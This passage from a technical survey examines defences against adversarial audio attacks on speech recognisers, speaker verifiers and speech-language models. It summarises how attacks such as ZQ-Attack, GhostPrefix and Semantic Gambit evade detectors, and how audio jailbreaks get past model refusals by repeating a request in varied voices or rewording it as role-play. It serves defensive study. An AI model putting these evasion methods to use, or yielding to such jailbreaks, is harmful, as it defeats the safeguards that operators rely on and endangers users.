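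Adding noise nearly doubled the equal error rate, from 1.05% to 1.92%, although Chang and colleagues describe the effect on normal use as minor. If those rates held in practice, a service with a million genuine logins a day would wrongly reject about 8,700 more of them, compared with the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example. This estimate is rough because it comes from 100 genuine recordings for each of two speakers. Even so, it seems better to add noise only for accounts that the detector has already flagged. The attacker would then get scores unaffected by the noise only until the first alarm, which comes after a small fraction of the queries FakeBob needs.

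### Keeping records of what people said

Storage is a lesser problem. A million three-second recordings take up 96 gigabytes as raw audio, or about 4.8 gigabytes as Shazam-style hashes. A month of hashes would fit on an ordinary laptop. Lee and colleagues' image detector needed only about 25 megabytes, mostly for recent scores. It records image fragments in Bloom filters, which are compact tables that show whether an item has probably appeared before without storing the item itself. To stay small, the detector discards the runs that have gone longest without a new query, so it might discard the record of an attacker who waits a long time between queries.

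Privacy is harder to protect because even a record from which nobody can recover the original input may reveal what someone submitted. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with Blacklight, whose memory covers all users. An outsider can submit an image and learn from a rejection that somebody else has already sent it. The researchers submitted 1,000 images that simulated users had already sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,000 that those users had not sent. The rejections correctly showed which group each image belonged to in all 2,000 cases.

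A shared memory of speech would probably leak in the same way. Suppose a journalist sends a leaked recording to a transcription service, and the company that made the recording wants to know who has it. The company could submit its own copy, and a rejection would show that someone had used the service to transcribe it. An outsider would need a copy of the recording and couldn't just guess the words, because another person saying them would produce a different waveform.

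Separate memories for each account would close this leak, but an attacker could then avoid detection by changing accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which the detector rejects a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones. It would then be hard to infer the journalist's single submission from the timing of a rejection. The detector would react a few queries later, which matters little against FakeBob but could matter against an attack that needs only a few dozen queries.

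The operator can also limit what the records contain. A verifier's embeddings identify people, so a stolen database of them would be sensitive, and a query detector doesn't need to store them. Blacklight replaces the secret value used in its hashes whenever it clears the memory. Someone who stole the hashes without that value couldn't easily test them against their own recordings.

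## Attacks that leave little or nothing to see

Some attackers build adversarial speech without contacting the operator, and others produce it so quickly that there are no trial versions. No improvement to a stateful detector can help it detect either kind of attack before the audio is finished. Other attackers send trial queries, but the queries sound different from one another, or the attacker disguises them or spreads them across accounts. The operator still receives this evidence, so a better detector could use it.

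### No queries while the attacker builds the audio

In 2024, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* introduced ZQ-Attack, which makes commercial services transcribe a chosen command without querying them first. It hides a quiet spoken version of the command in a song and adjusts the sound until four public recognisers all transcribe the command. These surrogate models have two basic designs, so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on either.

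The researchers tried ten commands, such as "open the door", on four online services (Microsoft Azure, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI), 16 open-source recognisers, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Every command worked on every system. The average success rate rose from 81% with one surrogate to 99% with two and 100% with four. With four, making the audio took about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

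A command counted as a success if at least one version of it worked, so an attacker may have to try more than one. For Siri and Alexa, the researchers made ten versions of each command, and on average 6.6 worked. An attacker trying them in random order would need about one and a half attempts on average, which would leave almost nothing in a query history. Attackers with poorer surrogates would need more attempts. A stateful detector might notice those, but *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* calls this an open question even for images, because nobody has tested it systematically.

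This leaves post-hoc detection, but neither of the two detectors that the researchers tried on ZQ-Attack worked. One transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. The other gives the recording to several recognisers and flags it if they disagree. All ten commands still worked on all four online services at every setting. The second detector's failure is unsurprising, because the attacker tuned the audio so that different recognisers would agree on the wrong transcript.

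Checking the pauses for noise, as MEH-FEST does, would probably fail against ZQ-Attack too, because the attack limits the perturbation at each moment to a fraction of the music's loudness and so adds almost nothing where the song is silent. People were better at noticing something wrong. In a listening test with 38 participants, 72% of the answers described the recordings as noisy when a loudspeaker played them. But even after listening twice, participants recognised only 4% of the hidden commands through the loudspeaker and 23% through headphones.

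The untargeted attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) converts the speech into a more abstract representation, changes that slightly instead of adding noise to the waveform, and uses a vocoder (a network that generates audio) to turn the result back into speech. The attacker needs one public model (Whisper-small) and about ten seconds of computing per recording.

On models the attacker had not used, the word error rate was on average 26.6 percentage points higher than with the best earlier attack. The error rate reached 53% on Whisper-large, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec2. People who transcribed the same kind of audio got 5.5% of the words wrong. When the researchers played recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again with smartphones, the error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech. They did not test commercial services.

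Models trained to resist adversarial audio were little help. Four such versions of Whisper-small had error rates of 67–71% under this attack, compared with 30–39% under the strongest earlier one. The researchers also tried filtering and cleaning the audio first, but did not test a detector that flags suspicious recordings. A noise detector would probably work poorly, since the attack discourages extra energy at the high frequencies that MEH-FEST measures. A synthetic-speech detector might work better because a vocoder generated the whole recording, but it would also flag customers who legitimately use synthetic voices.

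*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) describes an attack that does not require knowing what the victim will say. The attacker computes a sound of about one second that changes the transcript of whatever speech follows it. The same sound works for different speakers and sentences, so the attacker can prepare it long in advance and play it just before somebody talks. One kind of sound makes the recogniser insert a phrase before the real transcript, and another replaces the transcript entirely.

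The inserted phrase appeared 97.6% of the time, averaged over 13 open-source models. Replacing the whole transcript worked 93.4% of the time on the eight models tested. When the sound was played through a loudspeaker, in tests on three models, these rates were 91.5% and 89.5%. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker was only 10 or 20 centimetres from the microphone. In one demonstration, a note-taking program's summary of a meeting included the cancellation of next week's meeting, which none of the participants had mentioned.

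GhostPrefix requires much more knowledge of the target than the other two attacks, because the attacker computes the sound using the target model's weights. Liu and colleagues did not test whether it works on proprietary services. In another demonstration, they attacked a voice assistant while Zoom transcribed the same conversation, and the inserted phrase did not appear in Zoom's transcript. Based on this single example, comparing the output of two recognisers might expose GhostPrefix, although it failed against ZQ-Attack.

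The attacker also reuses the sound, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the operator fingerprint the first second of many incoming streams and search for a sound that recurs. They did not test this. This method couldn't detect the attack while the sound is being generated, because that happens entirely on the attacker's computer, but it might detect the second or third use.

False alarms would be a serious problem, because Liu and colleagues made their sounds resemble phone notifications and car horns. Many customers own phones with the same notification tone, so the operator would constantly find harmless matches. A list of known tones would not solve this by itself, because an altered tone would probably match the genuine one. The perturbations were on average 13 to 25 decibels quieter than the sounds they were based on, depending on the model, and fingerprints of the kind used to identify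 songs are designed to ignore differences of that size. The operator would need a closer comparison to tell the two tones apart.

### Audio made while someone is speaking

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes Semantic Gambit, an attack that makes a new perturbation for each target while they are still speaking. It transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech and uses a language model to predict the next words. A second network uses the audio and the predicted text to generate a three-second perturbation, which the attacker adds to the speech that follows. The whole calculation takes about 0.6 seconds on average.

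The attack raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec 2.0 recogniser from 2.05% to as much as 35.63%, assuming the perturbation begins the instant the attacker stops listening. That is impossible if the calculation takes 0.6 seconds. With delays of half a second and one second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%.

The advantage of predicting the words also shrinks with a realistic delay. Averaged over the four listening times, the text added about 12 percentage points to the error rate with no delay, but only two or three with a delay. It's unclear why the text helps. With no delay, the attack did better with the language model's guesses than with the recogniser's transcript of the words about to be attacked, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on guessing correctly.

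The attacker also needs the target model or a closely related one. Xie and colleagues trained the generating network beforehand using the target's gradients. The resulting perturbations had some effect on HuBERT, a model of similar design, whose error rate reached 19%, but almost none on Whisper-small. All the tests were digital, and Xie and colleagues leave loudspeaker playback and defenders who adapt to the attack for later work.

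FakeBob searches by querying the operator, but Semantic Gambit does its long search while the attacker trains the network, before the conversation begins. During the conversation, the attacker's computer generates the perturbation by running the trained network once. The operator receives only the victim's ordinary speech and then the finished perturbation, so there are no earlier trial queries for a detector to flag.

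An operator could still try to react within the three seconds. The start of the stream contains the same speaker in the same room without the perturbation, so a detector could use it as a reference and look for noise that begins suddenly. Detection could be fast enough, since MEH-FEST runs in only a few milliseconds. However, turning on a tap would cause a similar change, and three seconds of continuous speech may contain no pause to examine.

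No one appears to have tested such a detector. If it raised an alarm after one second, the first few words of a live caption would already be wrong, but a voice assistant could still decline to act on the sentence.

### The same request in many voices

A speech-language model answers spoken requests directly, and its developers usually train it to refuse harmful ones. Getting past that refusal is called a jailbreak. An attacker may succeed by repeating the request in different voices until the model answers, without computing a perturbation.

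In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests. They made 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version obtained a harmful answer. In one test they varied the synthetic speaker's age, sex, accent, emotion, speed and language. In the other they kept one English recording and applied ordinary audio effects, such as noise, compression and pitch changes.

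They also tried two defences. The first was an input guard, a separate model that examines each recording and blocks any it classifies as malicious. The second was a defensive prompt, an added instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests.

| Defence | Success with the plain request | Success with 20 varied voices | Success with 20 audio effects | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
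| None | 7.1% | 45.8% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
| Input guard | 4.4% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 46.1% |

The guard did almost nothing against varied voices. The prompt worked much better, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

The first of the 20 versions was always the plain request, which worked 7.1% of the time without a defence. The other 19 therefore account for about five-sixths of the successes with varied voices and two-thirds of those with audio effects. An operator that recognised and blocked the repeats would remove most of the attacker's advantage.

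The detectors described so far are poorly suited to this. Song-style fingerprints can tell apart two performances of the same song, and two synthetic voices produce quite different waveforms even when they speak the same words. Fingerprints should still work after added noise and compression, but changing the pitch or speed moves the peaks they rely on. A test for drifting scores would probably find nothing, because the attacker chose the versions at random rather than in response to earlier answers. The probe that detected AdvWave-P's perturbations would probably miss these recordings, since it classified ordinary noise and compression as harmless.

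A better way to match the queries is by their words. Feng and colleagues used a Whisper model to transcribe a sample of 160 recordings with audio effects and found an average word error rate of 1.9%. A detector that compared transcripts should therefore recognise nearly all the repeats, starting with the second query. Feng and colleagues did not test such a detector, and used the transcripts only to check that the requests were still intelligible.

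Repeated requests are harder to detect when the attacker varies the voice, because the attacker also translates the request. The 20 versions were spread over ten languages, and a Korean transcript has no words in common with a German one. But with only ten languages, one must repeat by the eleventh query, and if each were equally likely, the first repeat would come at about the fifth query on average. Two versions in the same language should have nearly the same transcript whatever the voice, because they come from the same translation. An operator could also translate every transcript into English before comparing them, which might reveal the repetition at the second query.

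Transcript matching would also raise false alarms. Thousands of people ask a voice assistant about the weather every morning, so the operator should compare requests only within an account, or compare only those the model has refused. Some false alarms would remain even then, because harmless users may often repeat a refused request. The undefended models in this study refused 17.1% of the harmless requests, some of which touched on sensitive subjects.

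The voice could help separate these cases. Suppose one account repeats a refused question in an elderly man's voice, then in a young woman's, and then in Portuguese. A frustrated customer would normally keep the same voice, and people who share a device at home are unlikely to take turns repeating the same refused request. This combination of signals would need testing on real users, particularly those who switch languages or use synthetic speech because they cannot speak.

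An attacker can avoid repetition by rewording the request. Feng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request as a role-playing scenario, and a single recording of each rewritten request succeeded 37.6% of the time. With only one query per request, there was no pattern to find in the waveforms or transcripts. The input guard was more useful here, reducing the success rate to 16.2%.

### Disguised and scattered queries

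An attacker who knows that the operator compares queries can make them look unrelated. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested their image detector against such adaptive attackers, who weakened it but did not defeat it completely.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a 2026 evaluation from Birmingham City University, examined three newer image detectors: AdvQDet, the one in *Mind the Gap*, and the query-graph detector of Li, Zhang and colleagues. Each detector's developers had reported that a leading adaptive attack never succeeded against it, but the evaluation found that other attacks got past each one often enough to undermine the claim of complete protection. Randomly cropping and resizing each image made AdvQDet considerably harder to evade, so a stateful detector may work better in combination with another defence.

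AdvQDet also raised false alarms in the evaluation. On a collection of German traffic signs, it often mistook one kind of sign for a copy of another. At the stricter of its two thresholds, it wrongly flagged 73% of signs for a speed limit of 80, but only 0.5% of stop signs. A speech detector could have similar trouble with a voice login that asks every customer to say the same phrase, because all the harmless queries would have the same words and much the same rhythm.

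The researchers ask that future tests of stateful detectors do five things:

1. Measure how often the detector flags harmless inputs.
2. Include attacks that limit the largest change to any single value, as FakeBob does with audio samples, because this kind of attack is generally harder to defend against.
3. Restart the attack several times from different random starting points.
4. Try several limits on the size of the perturbation.
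5. Include an adaptive attack designed to evade the detector.

A patient attacker can start over each time the detector clears its memory. If a detector catches 90% of single attempts, and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the detector would have only about a 35% chance of catching all ten.

The speech detector of Guo, Sun and colleagues has not been through all five tests. Its false alarm rate has not yet been measured on new recordings, and it has not been tested against an attack on the fingerprint itself.

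Better detection could still help against disguised queries because the operator receives them, and a heavier disguise tends to make each answer less useful to the attacker.

An attacker who spreads queries across accounts learns just as much from the answers, but a defender can counter this by keeping a shared memory of queries from all accounts. An attacker could also divide the queries between two companies whose systems respond similarly. Neither company would then have the full record, and better software at one could not recover the queries sent to the other.

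### Coverage by type of attack

In this table, "tested" means researchers ran a detector on the attack, whether or not it worked. "Inferred" means the answer rests on related evidence, and "impossible" means the operator receives no trial queries.

| Attack | Detection during generation | Post-hoc detection |
|---|---|---|
| FakeBob, on speaker verification | Inferred: image detectors recognise similar runs of queries | Tested: MEH-FEST missed 1 of 1,872 recordings made against GMM verifiers |
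| Devil's Whisper, on commercial speech recognition | Tested: detection rate of 84.74% over 75-query windows | Inferred: detectors have worked on other finished attacks |
| PhantomSound and other transcript-only attacks, on speech recognition | Inferred: the attacker sends many similar recordings | Inferred: detectors have worked on other finished attacks |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, on a private copy of a speech recogniser | Impossible | Tested: DistriBlock's average AUROC was 0.99 against clean speech |
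| ZQ-Attack, on speech recognition | Impossible | Tested: two detectors failed to stop any of the ten commands |
| Feature-vocoder attack, on speech recognition | Impossible | Inferred: noise detectors would probably do badly |
| GhostPrefix, on speech recognition | Impossible | Inferred: comparing recognisers or finding reused sounds might work |
| Semantic Gambit, on speech recognition | Impossible | Inferred: a sudden change in noise might reveal it |
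| Repeated requests in varied voices, on speech-language models | Inferred: transcripts could match where waveforms do not | Tested: an input guard reduced success only from 45.8% to 44.1% |
| Unrelated queries mixed into an attack, on speech recognition | Tested: detection fell to 0–5% when 60% of queries were fake | Inferred: the finished recording is no harder to detect |
| Adaptive attacks, on image classifiers | Tested: attackers weakened every detector in the two studies | Inferred: disguising the queries does not hide the finished image |
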